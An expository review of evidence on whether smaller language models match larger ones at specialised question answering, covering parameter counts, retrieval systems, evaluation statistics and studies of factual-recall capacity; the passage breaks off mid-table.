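# Can smaller language models match much larger ones at answering questions in a specialised field?

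## Model size, architecture and the kinds of comparison

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token using its parameters, which are numbers learned in training. Models range from under a billion parameters to trillions, and larger ones generally need more memory and more expensive hardware. Many studies report that a model with a few billion to a few tens of billions of parameters answers questions in medicine, law, finance or science about as well as one several times its size. Some credit "architectural efficiency". If the studies are right, a hospital or law firm could run such a model on its own machine and lose little accuracy.

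In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Scientific Code Understanding*, Nobile, Adelmann and Sadr (2026) report a typical case. They built a system that answers questions about IPPL, a C++ library for particle simulations, and tested seven models on 100 questions. Another model, GPT-5.5, scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters (9B) averaged 0.795, and the 32B version averaged 0.765. The 7B model also beat the 32B one in the older Qwen2.5 family, but the larger model scored higher in Google's Gemma 4 family. They say the reason is unclear but still conclude that "architectural and alignment improvements outweigh raw scale for this task", and both the result and that explanation should be treated more cautiously.

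### Total and active parameters

A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several alternative blocks, called experts, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, whose router picks two of eight experts, so only 13B of the model's 47B parameters are active for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b activates a much smaller share, 5.1B of 116.8B parameters, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

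The arithmetic per token depends on the number of active parameters, but memory depends on the total, because the router may pick any expert for the next token. In tests on mobile hardware, *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) found that OLMoE-1B-7B, with nearly 7B parameters in total, ran about as fast as dense models of 1B to 2B and used about as much energy, while needing as much storage as a far larger model. Developers can reduce memory use through quantisation, which stores parameters with fewer bits but sometimes lowers accuracy. OpenAI stores the experts of gpt-oss-120b at 4.25 bits per parameter, and the model fits on one 80 GB graphics processor.

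Below, "small" means up to about 10B total parameters, "mid-sized" about 10B to 40B, and "large" about 70B or more. gpt-oss-120b is therefore a large model, although its active parameter count falls in the small range. Neither total nor active parameter count ranks models reliably. Within the Qwen3.5 family, *Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) found that a dense 27B model beat a 122B model with 10B active parameters in several settings. For many closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, nobody outside the company knows either count. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) could establish only lower bounds on their size, so a claim to have matched a closed model "ten times larger" usually relies on a guess about that model's size.

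### How a system answers from documents

A model answers closed-book when it relies only on what it learned in training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system first searches a document collection and adds the passages it finds to the prompt, the text that the model receives. Feldman, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Healthier LLMs*, built a typical system of this kind using UK government public health guidance. If a head teacher asked how long a child with chickenpox should stay off school, the system would search the guidance for passages on the question before the model answered.

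Before anyone asked a question, Feldman and colleagues split 687 guidance documents at their headings into 5,358 passages and attached to each passage the headings above it. An embedding model then turned every passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar vectors.

When the question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the system ranks the passages by how closely their vectors point in the same direction. This can find a passage about "varicella" and "exclusion periods" that never mentions chickenpox or staying off school. A separate keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the question. BM25, a standard scoring rule that Abdallah, Holdcroft and colleagues (2026) set out in *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?*, gives more credit for rare words than for common ones, less and less for each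 repetition, and adjusts for the length of the passage. Feldman and colleagues merged the two rankings with this formula:

$$R(d) = \frac{\alpha}{60 + r_{\text{meaning}}(d)} + \frac{1-\alpha}{60 + r_{\text{keyword}}(d)}$$

Here each *r* is the rank of passage *d* in one of the two lists, and α sets the weight of the search by meaning. With α at 0.75, the best value for the paper's strongest embedding model, a passage ranked third by meaning and first by keyword scores 0.01600, just above the 0.01587 for a passage ranked first by meaning and tenth by keyword.

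The system then copies the top few passages into the prompt, together with the question and an instruction to use them, and the language model writes its answer. The searching component is called the retriever, and the answering model is called the reader. Either can fail while the other works. If the chickenpox passage never reaches the prompt, even an excellent reader can answer only from its training. To test the reader alone, experimenters skip the search and supply an oracle passage, chosen because it contains the answer.

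### Three meanings of "architectural efficiency"

Sources use "architecture", or close variants of the term, to mean the model's internal design, how its developer trained it, or the system around it. Claims about each need different evidence.

Architecture includes the choice between dense and mixture-of-experts layers. *K2-Horizon* (2026) comes fairly close to testing the effect of this choice, since one laboratory built both models it compares. The mixture-of-experts model, with 36B total and 4B active parameters, scored within a few points of the dense 32B model on every benchmark.

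A model's training recipe consists of the data, the amount of training and the later tuning. On *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese financial certification exams, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 3.5 points higher than Kimi K3. Both models have 2.8 trillion parameters, and the developer made K3.1 Pro by tuning K3 further, so the extra tuning probably explains the gain.

In *Architecture Matters More Than Scale*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use "architecture" to mean pipeline design, which is everything outside the model: how the system splits documents, searches them and fills the prompt. They ran four pipelines around a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the share of exactly correct answers to questions about financial reports ranged from 23.6% to 35.4%. That is a large effect given that the model stayed the same. But they tested only one size of model, so the experiment cannot support the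 title's claim that architecture matters more than scale.

The IPPL comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size. Qwen3.5 and Qwen2.5 come from different generations, with different designs and training. The passages in the 9B model's prompt included explanations of the code that 14B and 32B models had written in advance, so its answers drew partly on the work of mid-sized models. The pipeline also had a large effect. Nobile and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.720 in their system but 0.520 when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, handled the search. That difference is more than six times the gap between Qwen3.5 9B and the 32B model.

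### Why released models rarely separate design from training

Developers who change a model's design nearly always change its training too. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the smallest Gemma 4 model, E2B, as roughly matching the older Gemma 3 27B with a tenth of the parameters. But the company also changed the internal design, added a thinking mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and adjusted the later tuning to suit. No one can tell from the scores how much each change contributed. The figure of a tenth is based on E2B's "effective" count of 2.3B parameters, which leaves out part of its embedding tables. By its total count of 5B, E2B is about a fifth the size of Gemma 3 27B.

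In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate such influences statistically, using the design and data of 92 open models to predict their benchmark scores. Adding these details to model size and the number of training tokens cut the prediction error by 3% to 28%. Design choices unrelated to size had only minor effects, but they excluded mixture-of-experts models, the most important design change of recent years. They caution that existing models "intertwine a number of design decisions", and that causal claims need training runs that vary one thing at a time.

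Other papers are less careful in attributing results to architecture. *From "Help" to Helpful* (2026) credits "architectural efficiency and training quality" for the strong performance of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which has an estimated size of 20B. *Benchmarking Multimodal RAG through a Chart-based Document Question-Answering Generation Framework* (2025) credits "thoughtful architecture design" for a 7B model performing close to a 90B one. *BhashaBench V1* (2025), a benchmark of Indian professional knowledge, credits design and training for gpt-oss-120b's lead over GPT-4o in finance, although GPT-4o did better in law. It also assumes that GPT-4o is the larger model, though OpenAI has not published its size.

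Comparing models within one family makes the effects of size and architecture easier to isolate. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) reports a separate trend for its Qwen3.5 models because "parameter count does not order capability across families". *Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Can Be Strong and Efficient Retrievers* (2026) is stricter, treating a pairing of dense and mixture-of-experts models as controlled only where both come from one family and a dense model with a similar active parameter count exists. It classes pairings across generations as descriptive only.

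Even within a model family, different settings can distort a comparison of sizes. *From Small to Large* (2026) found that Qwen 3.5 35B beat Qwen 3.5 9B by 1.4 points on medical multiple-choice questions when only the smaller model used its reasoning mode, and by 4.3 points when neither did.

### Four comparisons that look alike

"A small model matched a large one" can describe any of four experiments.

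| Comparison | What differs between the two sides | What a close result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Small model with documents, large model without | Size and access to documents | Documents can make up for size |
| Both models with the same documents | The reader | A larger reader adds little once the search is done |
| Both models closed-book | Size, and whatever each learned in training | The small model knows the tested material about as well |
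| Small model trained for the field, large general model | Size and specialised training | Specialised training can make up for size on that test |

Confusing the comparisons in the top two rows is the most serious mistake. Feldman and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B answered 97.9% of multiple-choice questions correctly with documents, while GPT-4.5, which appears to be much larger, answered 92.5% correctly without them. An organisation that can give documents to the small model can usually give them to the large one too, and the result doesn't show what GPT-4.5 would have scored with them. It is therefore good evidence for buying a search system, but weak evidence about which model to use with it.

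Closed-book tests involve no document search, so they provide little evidence about how a system will perform when it can consult documents. Tests of specialised models also need the same model without the specialised training as a control, because otherwise a good score may simply reflect a strong starting model. Feldman and colleagues included a close equivalent by testing MedGemma 27B, a medical model, alongside the general Gemma 3 27B.

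### How researchers score answers

Exact match gives credit only when the answer equals a reference answer. It takes little compute and is repeatable, but it can mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. Liu, Yang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, without added search or memory, scored 31.9% by exact match on single financial questions and 58.3% when a model graded the same answers.

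Multiple choice avoids disputes about format, but it shows the model the correct answer, so the model can eliminate the wrong options or guess. Feldman and colleagues cite work by Singh and others in which accuracy fell by an average of 39.4% when models had to write their own answers. Multiple choice can also shrink the gap between larger and smaller models. Across six pairs of models in *From Small to Large*, the larger model led by an average of 7.2 points with the options shown and 10.9 points without them.

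Grading by another model can handle free text, but the grader makes mistakes too. In the conversational half of the study by Liu, Yang and colleagues, the grading model scored one pipeline highest of four, at 63.8%, although that pipeline had the lowest numerical accuracy, at 43.2%. Its answers were fluent but often contained the wrong number. Feldman and colleagues checked their own grader, gpt-oss-120b, against two human reviewers on 100 answers, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. On whether an answer stuck to the guidance, kappa was 0.64 with one reviewer and 0.71 with the other. On factual consistency it was 0.06 and 0.17, which is close to chance level.

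### What counts as a match

Studies often declare a match when the difference between two scores is not statistically significant. This is a mistake, because almost any two models will show no significant difference on a small enough test. In the IPPL case, the 9B model scored 0.795 and the 32B model 0.765, with standard errors of 0.034 and 0.035. If the scores are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a lead of about 13 points for the 9B model to a lead of about 7 points for the 32B model. The data therefore show neither that the 9B model is better nor that the two are equal.

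To support a claim that two models match, researchers should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, say two points, and then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such equivalence tests. It also cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, so the true intervals would be wider. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the difference between two models' scores question by question, which usually narrows the interval because the same questions tend to be hard for both.

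Even so, detecting a small gap takes many questions. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, calculates how many a test needs for an 80% chance of detecting a given difference. By a similar calculation, using the spread of scores in the IPPL test and no pairing, detecting a true gap of three points would take about 2,000 questions, while Nobile and colleagues had 100.

An average can also hide differences that offset each other. Gemma 4 E2B scored higher than Gemma 3 27B on a mathematics competition (37.5 to 20.8) but lower on MMLU Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning (60.0 to 67.6). The MMLU Pro scores matter more for someone who wants a model to recall facts in a specialised field.

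When two models both score close to 100%, a small difference in accuracy can mean a large relative difference in errors. With documents supplied, Llama 3.1 8B scored 97.9% on the public health questions and Llama 3.3 70B scored 99.5%. Over the benchmark's 7,929 questions, the smaller model therefore gave about four times as many wrong answers, roughly 167 against 40. The 70B model had also generated the questions, which may have raised its score.

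## How stored facts and reasoning scores vary with size across released models

Gemma 4 E2B scored higher than the much larger Gemma 3 27B in competition mathematics but lower on a broad test of knowledge. Many other releases show the same pattern. Small models have caught up with the large models of a year or so earlier on reasoning and coding benchmarks, but models of a given size have hardly improved since 2023 on questions about obscure facts. The usual explanation is that better training can teach a model to reason with fewer parameters, whereas every arbitrary fact takes up additional space. This probably does limit how many facts a model can ultimately store, but released models seem to be well short of that limit.

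### How many facts a parameter can hold

A model that reasons well can work out facts that follow from others, but it can't work out the year a university was founded. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates that general knowledge narrows such a year to about 500 possibilities. Picking the right one takes about nine bits of information, since nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish 512 possibilities. A model answering closed-book must either have stored those bits or guess.

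Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much of this kind of information a model can hold. (This is Yuanzhi Li. Below, "Li" alone means Bojie Li, who wrote the probes.) They generated biographies of invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. Because these details were random, they could calculate how much information the biographies contained. A birth date, one of 67,200 possibilities, takes about 16 bits, and an employer, one of 263, takes about 8. The city where the person works adds none, because it is always the city of the employer's headquarters, so a model can derive it. Including a random pronoun, one person's details take about 48 bits.

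The researchers then trained GPT-2-style models of many sizes from scratch on the biographies and calculated the minimum information each model must have stored to reach its accuracy. This minimum was about 2 bits per parameter, or about 24 parameters per person, when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. The models could also answer questions about the people, so they had stored usable knowledge rather than just text to recite.

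Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure, 3.6 bits, by a different method. They measured how much of a text a model had memorised by how much access to the model shortened the text's encoding. They trained the models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so any shortening had to come from memory. The models in their main table of capacities had only 80,000 to 6.9 million parameters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed their method with another set of small models and found about 0.8 bits, which it treats as the most its models achieved, not as an upper limit. The estimates therefore differ more than fourfold depending on the set-up. The 2-bit figure is the most relevant here because it comes from facts that a model could give in answer to a question.

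At 2 bits per parameter, an 8B model could store 16 billion bits and a 70B model 140 billion. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the figures would be 29 billion and 252 billion. The larger model has almost nine times the capacity in both cases, but Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that even a 7B model, at 14 billion bits, can store more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. If they are right, an 8B model has room for the facts of any one profession, and its failures on specialist questions are more likely to come from facts it didn't learn in training than from a lack of capacity.

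In their other experiments, storage fell to 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared only 100 times in training. When seven-eighths of the training text was also junk, the capacity for useful facts fell by a further factor of 20. Putting a marker at the start of every useful passage, much as a web address might identify a good source, reduced that loss to a factor of 2, so a model of the same size retained ten times as many useful facts. Architecture mattered far less, since every design they tried stored close to 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact.

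Quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, can also reduce capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li found no loss at 8 bits, but one common 4-bit method cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. At those rates, a 70B model at 4 bits could hold about 49 billion bits of knowledge, while a 35B model at 8 bits, which takes up the same memory, could hold 70 billion. These figures apply to models filled to capacity. Models that hold less than they could may lose less, and Allen-Zhu and Li didn't compare other 4-bit methods.

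### The Densing Law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how much performance developers get from each parameter. They define the capability density ρ of a model *M* as

$$\rho(M) = \frac{\hat{N}(S_M)}{N_M}$$

where *N* is the model's actual size, *S* is its benchmark score, and *N̂* is its "effective size", the size at which a reference model would get the same score. A 4B model that scores as well as a 12B reference model has a density of 3.

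To find the effective size, Xiao and colleagues needed a curve connecting the reference model's size to its score. They trained six sizes of reference model, from 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters, on varying amounts of data, and fitted

$$L = aN^{-\alpha} + bD^{-\beta}$$

Here *D* is the number of training tokens and *L* is the loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. Models this small mostly guess at random on real benchmarks, so their scores can't be used to predict those of larger models. To relate loss to score, the team therefore fitted an S-shaped curve to results from larger, fully trained models in the MiniCPM-3 family. They then used both curves in reverse, with *D* fixed at one trillion tokens, to estimate the loss for a given score and then the model size for that loss.

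Because *D* is fixed, the reference design trained on 15 trillion tokens would score better than the reference curve predicts. Its density would therefore be above 1 with no change in architecture. Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the growth in density to more and better training data, and note that Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. The law is therefore weak evidence for claims of "architectural efficiency".

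The first version of the "Densing Law" paper calculated density, or performance relative to size, for 29 open models on five benchmarks. One benchmark (MMLU) mainly tests knowledge, and the others test logic, mathematics and coding. The highest density among released models doubled about every 3.3 months. The later version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and puts the doubling time at 3.5 months (Tsinghua University, 2025, *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*). At that rate, the size needed for a given score falls about elevenfold in a year, so the best new 7B model would match a 70B model from a year before. This trend describes the models with the highest density at each point, and a typical new model does worse.

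The exact rate is open to doubt. Gemma 2 9B has a density of about 3, which means an effective size of about 27B, more than 30 times the size of the largest reference model that Xiao and colleagues trained. They also warn that some developers include benchmark-like material in training, which inflates scores. Benjamin and Lawrence (2026) add in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* that developers have been devoting more and more computation to small models, which could produce the same trend. Still, few people would dispute that small models have improved very quickly on tests of this kind.

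### Li's test of obscure facts

Li wanted to know whether the same thing had happened to factual recall. The test has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, mostly easy ones. Another 557 came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and 345 are about the work of computer scientists, many of them little known. Li wrote or collected the rest by hand. Benjamin and Lawrence quote a tier-4 question about the year National Pingtung University of Education was founded (1940). Li excluded questions whose answers follow from a rule.

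Li sorted the questions into seven tiers by which of six "landmark" models of increasing size answered them correctly. A question went into tier 3, for example, if Qwen3 32B answered it correctly and Qwen2.5 7B did not. Tier 7 consists of questions that no landmark answered correctly. Li dropped the roughly 15% of candidates on which a smaller landmark succeeded and a larger one failed. Scores are based on the 1,311 questions that passed a check for ambiguity. A model's score is its average accuracy over the seven tiers, with no penalty for wrong answers.

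Li then compared size and score across 93 open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. The models ranged in size from 0.135B to 1,600B. Accuracy rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of size, by 15.9 points for each tenfold increase. Size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910).

To test for improvement over time, Li took 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and added the release date to the equation:

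$$\text{accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log_{10} N + \beta_2 t$$

Here *N* is model size in billions of parameters and *t* is the date in months. In this larger set, a fit on size alone gave a slope of 0.149, or 14.9 points per tenfold increase in size. Doubling a model's size adds 0.301 to its base-10 logarithm, which corresponds to about 4.5 points, and going from 8B to 70B corresponds to about 14 points.

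If the Densing Law held for these questions, scores at a fixed model size would rise as much every 3.5 months as they do when size doubles. That is 0.0129 a month, or about 15 points a year. The measured gain was 0.0013 a month, about a tenth of that, with a 95% interval from −0.0004 to +0.0033. This rules out the Densing Law's rate for obscure facts, but recall may still be improving slowly. The density of stored facts would double about every 14 months at the upper end of the interval, and in just under three years at the central estimate.

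The effect of size also depends on how obscure the fact is. A tenfold increase in size added 7 points in tier 1, 14 in tier 2, 28 in tier 3, 30 in tier 4 and 22 in tier 5, but only 8 in tier 6 and 2 in tier 7. Large models have the greatest advantage in the middle tiers because almost every model can recall the famous facts and almost none can recall the most obscure ones.

Letting a model reason before answering added only 2.3 points on average over 30 pairs of runs, and nothing in tier 7. Reasoning can help a model retrieve a fact it has partly stored, but can't supply one it hasn't stored at all.

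### Other benchmarks on the same scale

Li ran the same analysis on four established benchmarks, using developers' published scores. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions. MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, mix knowledge with reasoning, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that need a good deal of reasoning.

| Test | Open-weight models | R² of score against log size | Monthly gain at fixed size, in points |
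|---|---|---|---|
| Li's probes | 93 | 0.910 | +0.09 |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.904 | +0.03 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.705 | +0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.689 | +0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.520 | +1.99 |

The more a test depends on reasoning, the less size predicts the score and the faster models of a given size improve. On GPQA Diamond, models of a given size gain about 24 points a year. Part of that gain probably comes from newer models writing out long reasoning before they answer, which raises the score without adding parameters but takes more computation on every question. Developers don't publish every score for every model, so the rows cover different models, and the ten models with SimpleQA scores are too few to conclude much about that test.

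### Recall of scholarly references

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) also found a strong effect of size, using a very different test of recall. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from "energy" to "school dropout prevention in rural areas". An automated service looked up each reference and scored how well its title, authors, year and other details matched the published record. A model judged whether the reference was relevant, and the researchers multiplied the two scores to get a quality score between 0 and 1. The lead author co-founded the checking service, but the other authors organised a human check of its ratings. Reviewers agreed with the service on 94.4% of ratings and found no fabricated reference that it had passed.

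Across 16 dense models from 1B to 405B, quality rose with the logarithm of size, with an R² of 0.794. Smith and colleagues then added the topic's prominence:

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19)$$

*P* is the model's size in billions of parameters, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. *S* stands in for how often the topic appeared in training, which outsiders can't see. The equation explains 60% of the variation between individual combinations of model and topic, compared with 42% for size alone.

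The equation predicts that a model ten times larger will do equally well on a topic with about 1,600 times fewer publications. For "malaria prevention", with about 13,500 works, it predicts a quality of 0.12 for an 8B model and 0.36 for a 70B model. On the broad topic of "health", with 8.5 million works, the 8B model reaches 0.34, about the same as the 70B model on malaria prevention. The references show the same effect. The genuine papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B.

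Scores differed widely between model families. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.322, higher than Gemma 3 27B (0.220) and Qwen3 32B (0.285), and about six times as high as Qwen3 8B (0.054). Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.607, while the larger Mistral Large 2, with 123B parameters, scored only 0.364. Smith and colleagues suggest that training procedures or the choice of data explain these differences. Later tuning may also matter, since the newer Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.446, well below Llama 3.1 70B.

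Li's data contain similar offsets. The two Llama 70B models score like models about four times their size, and several small Qwen models score like models about a third of theirs. Because the offsets appear in two very different tests, they are unlikely to come from the choice of questions. When a model has to answer from memory, its family can matter as much as a fourfold difference in size. Size still matters a lot within a family, though. Llama 3.1 70B scored nearly twice as high as Llama 3.1 8B.

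### Total and active parameters as predictors of recall

A mixture-of-experts model computes with only its active parameters but could store facts in all of them. Li found that total parameter count predicted accuracy better than active count across 41 such models, with an R² of 0.67 compared with 0.41. Smith and colleagues added mixture-of-experts models to their chart by total size, bringing it to 28 models, and found that the trend stayed largely intact, with an R² of 0.712.

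The advantage of total over active parameter count is probably smaller than Li's two figures suggest. Benjamin and Lawrence point out that most of the active counts lie between about 10B and 40B, and a narrow range lowers R² by itself. In an earlier version of Li's data, estimates of a model's size from its score were typically off by a factor of 1.49 for total count and 1.69 for active count, a modest difference. Smith and colleagues don't report a fit for active parameters, but the scores they list for 12 mixture-of-experts models give an R² of roughly 0.75 for total count and 0.65 for active count.

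Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, two models from one family, give clearer evidence. Both use 17B active parameters, but Scout has 109B in total and Maverick has 400B. Scout scored 0.209 on the reference test and Maverick scored 0.605. Allen-Zhu and Li's training experiments also suggest that inactive experts store facts.

A model with a large total parameter count can still score poorly on recall. gpt-oss-120b scored 0.136, less than half the score of Llama 3.1 8B. If a mixture-of-experts model is trained well, its recall is close to what its total parameter count would suggest, and it runs at the speed of a smaller model.

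### Whether facts really resist compression

Li explains the contrast by dividing a model's parameters into those that store facts, those that carry out procedures such as reasoning, and those that handle language. Better training reduces the number of parameters needed for procedures and language, but storing facts takes a minimum number, set by their information content, that training can't reduce. The evidence for this comes entirely from comparing released models, which differ in many ways besides size and date.

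Benjamin and Lawrence re-ran an earlier version of the study and found two serious problems. That version deducted a point for each wrong answer, but its code raised any tier's negative average to zero, contrary to the paper's description. Removing this floor cut R² from 0.917 to 0.815. They also judged 131 questions (9.4%) to be ambiguous or wrong. With both problems corrected, the estimated size of GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Li replied that coding agents had generated the paper, code and data in about four days, and agreed that the method can't yet give reliable sizes for closed models. The figures given earlier come from the revised version, which drops the penalty for wrong answers.

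The trend over time remained flat when Benjamin and Lawrence refitted it with separate baselines for each developer and each model family, without reasoning variants, and without the landmark models. Its slope always stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero, whereas the Densing Law would have required about 1.2. They object only to Li's claim to have falsified the law, because its inventors never meant it to cover recall of rare facts.

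Li kept questions that larger landmark models answered and smaller ones missed. This selection builds a correlation with size into the test, so it must account for some of the R² of 0.910. It can't easily explain the flat trend over time, because the larger landmarks also tend to be newer, so the selection should favour newer models if anything. Smith and colleagues didn't select questions this way and still found that size matters a great deal.

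Refusals could hide some improvement. Li's scoring treats "I don't know" as ignorance, even when the model could have answered. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, compared with 72.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it also refused 85% of tier-5 questions, while the older model refused 15%. If newer open-weight models have also become more likely to refuse, the trend understates how much they have stored. The trend was also flat under the earlier scoring, which rated a refusal above a wrong answer, so refusals on unknown facts don't explain it. But a model that refuses to give a fact it has stored scores lower under both systems than if it had answered, and nobody has measured how often that happens.

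The argument is weakest where it infers an information limit from the flat trend. A storage limit would explain why recall has stopped improving only if models had reached it, and several results suggest they haven't. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7B model can store everything in English Wikipedia, yet tier 3 consists entirely of questions that Qwen2.5 7B got wrong, nearly half of them taken from Wikidata. Llama models also recall as much as models from other families several times their size, which would be impossible if every model had reached the limit. A likelier explanation is that developers have used the extra training for material that improves reasoning and coding, while rare facts still appear too seldom for models to learn them. One commenter on the re-analysis similarly guessed that learning very obscure facts isn't worth the money. If this explanation is right, a developer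 could get much better recall from a small model by repeating a field's facts often enough in training, though only up to the storage limit.

The claim that reasoning ability can be compressed into fewer parameters also needs some caution. Scores on well-known benchmarks can rise because the training data included test questions or because models reason for longer before answering, and neither makes the parameters more capable. But the contrast with factual recall would disappear only if these two effects explained nearly all of a 24-point annual gain on GPQA Diamond, which seems unlikely.

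### How far questions in a specialised field resemble obscure facts

Few professionals need the founding year of a provincial university, so it matters whether the facts they do need are equally rare in training text. Li found that recall depends less on how famous a subject is than on how often people write down the particular fact. Models recalled the founding years of academic journals about 20 points more often than the journals' prominence would predict, and the founding years of towns and other places 31 points less often. A town's founding year tends to appear once, in the history section of its Wikipedia page.

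By this reasoning, much of medicine and law should be fairly easy for models to recall. Thousands of documents repeat the standard treatment for a common disease or the holding of a leading case, so these facts probably behave like tiers 1 and 2, where a tenfold increase in size adds 7 to 14 points. The interactions of a rarely used drug, or an exception in one state's tax code, may be more like tiers 3 to 5, where the same increase adds 22 to 30 points. A small model can therefore match a large one on a test of mostly common facts, even though it fails much more often on rare details.

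Many professional questions also require calculating something or applying a rule, which makes them more like the questions in MMLU-Pro or GPQA Diamond. On these, a recent small model has a good chance of matching an older large one. Other questions concern a hospital's own protocols or a firm's contracts, which no developer had in its training data. A model of any size can answer those only if the system supplies the document. The model then needs to read and reason rather than recall the fact, and these are the abilities in which small models have improved fastest.

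## Training experiments that change the architecture and hold the rest fixed

Released models usually differ in both design and training, so researchers isolate the effect of architecture by training several models from scratch on the same data, changing one design feature and comparing the scores. In these experiments, new designs mostly save computation and only occasionally reduce the total number of parameters a model needs. Better training data has probably done more for small models, although much of the evidence comes from models far smaller than the ones people use.

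### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The computation needed to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOPs), is roughly

$$C = 6\,N_{\text{act}}\,D$$

where *N*<sub>act</sub> is the number of active parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. This means that experimenters can't hold everything equal at once. If a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model have the same total size and read the same text, the mixture-of-experts model uses less computation. If they use the same computation, it reads more text. Some apparent disagreements between studies come from this choice.

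Tuning matters too, because training settings that suit a new design can handicap the old one. In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models with 1.3B, 3B or 8B parameters, most of them on one trillion tokens, and tried two or three learning rates for every design. One change added "Canon layers", which add to each token's internal vector a weighted sum of the vectors for that token and the three before it. These layers increase the parameter count by less than 0.2%. Adding them to the 8B Transformer, the standard design for language models, raised its MMLU score from 60.6 to 62.4, though the new version also encoded word order slightly differently. The new version reached the plain model's final score with about 30% fewer training tokens, and the reduction was similar at 1.3B and 3B.

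Earlier tests of Canon layers in 1.3B-parameter models, trained on only 100B tokens, had shown no clear gain. A null result from a small experiment is therefore weak evidence that a design makes no difference.

Even so, none of the designs made up for a large difference in size. On MMLU, the best of eight 3B designs scored 58.2, below the plain 8B Transformer's 60.6, and the best 1.3B design scored 50.6, below the plain 3B Transformer's 53.2. Each 8B run cost about $100,000, and a 70B run on the same text would need almost nine times the computation. This helps explain why controlled experiments rarely include large dense models.

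### Mixture of experts

The router in a mixture-of-experts layer holds a learned vector *r* for each expert. It multiplies each of these by the vector *x* that represents the current token, and in the simplest version it picks the expert with the highest result:

$$i = \arg\max_j \; r_j^{\top} x$$

Other versions pick the top few experts and combine their outputs.

In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) tested whether extra experts help recall more than reasoning. They first trained models on phone books of random five-letter names and eight-digit numbers, and recorded the largest phone book that each model could recall with at least 90% accuracy. The size of that phone book depended on the model's total parameter count, however few parameters were active. One model with 42 million active parameters did better than a dense model with ten times as many parameters. They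 then trained models to find the shortest path between two points in a 50-point network. Extra experts helped little on this task, and accuracy followed the active parameter count. They also proved that single-layer models need a minimum layer width to solve some network problems, however many experts they have.

The same pattern appeared when Jelassi and colleagues trained models on about 65B tokens of ordinary text. Mixture-of-experts models matched dense models of the same total size on factual questions but did worse on common-sense and mathematics questions. Every model read the same amount of text, so the mixture-of-experts models used much less computation, which could explain part of the shortfall. To reduce this problem, the researchers also compared models that predicted unseen text equally well. The mixture-of-experts models then did better on facts and about as well on reasoning.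 Using experts does seem to help recall more than reasoning, but it doesn't necessarily make reasoning worse.

In a larger experiment, extra experts greatly improved reasoning. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained four models, each with 3.8B active parameters, on the same 262B tokens. Two of the models had Engram, a lookup table described below.

| | Dense | Experts | Experts and Engram | Experts and larger Engram |
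|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 4.1B | 26.7B | 26.7B | 39.5B |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 33.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (facts) | 15.1 | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
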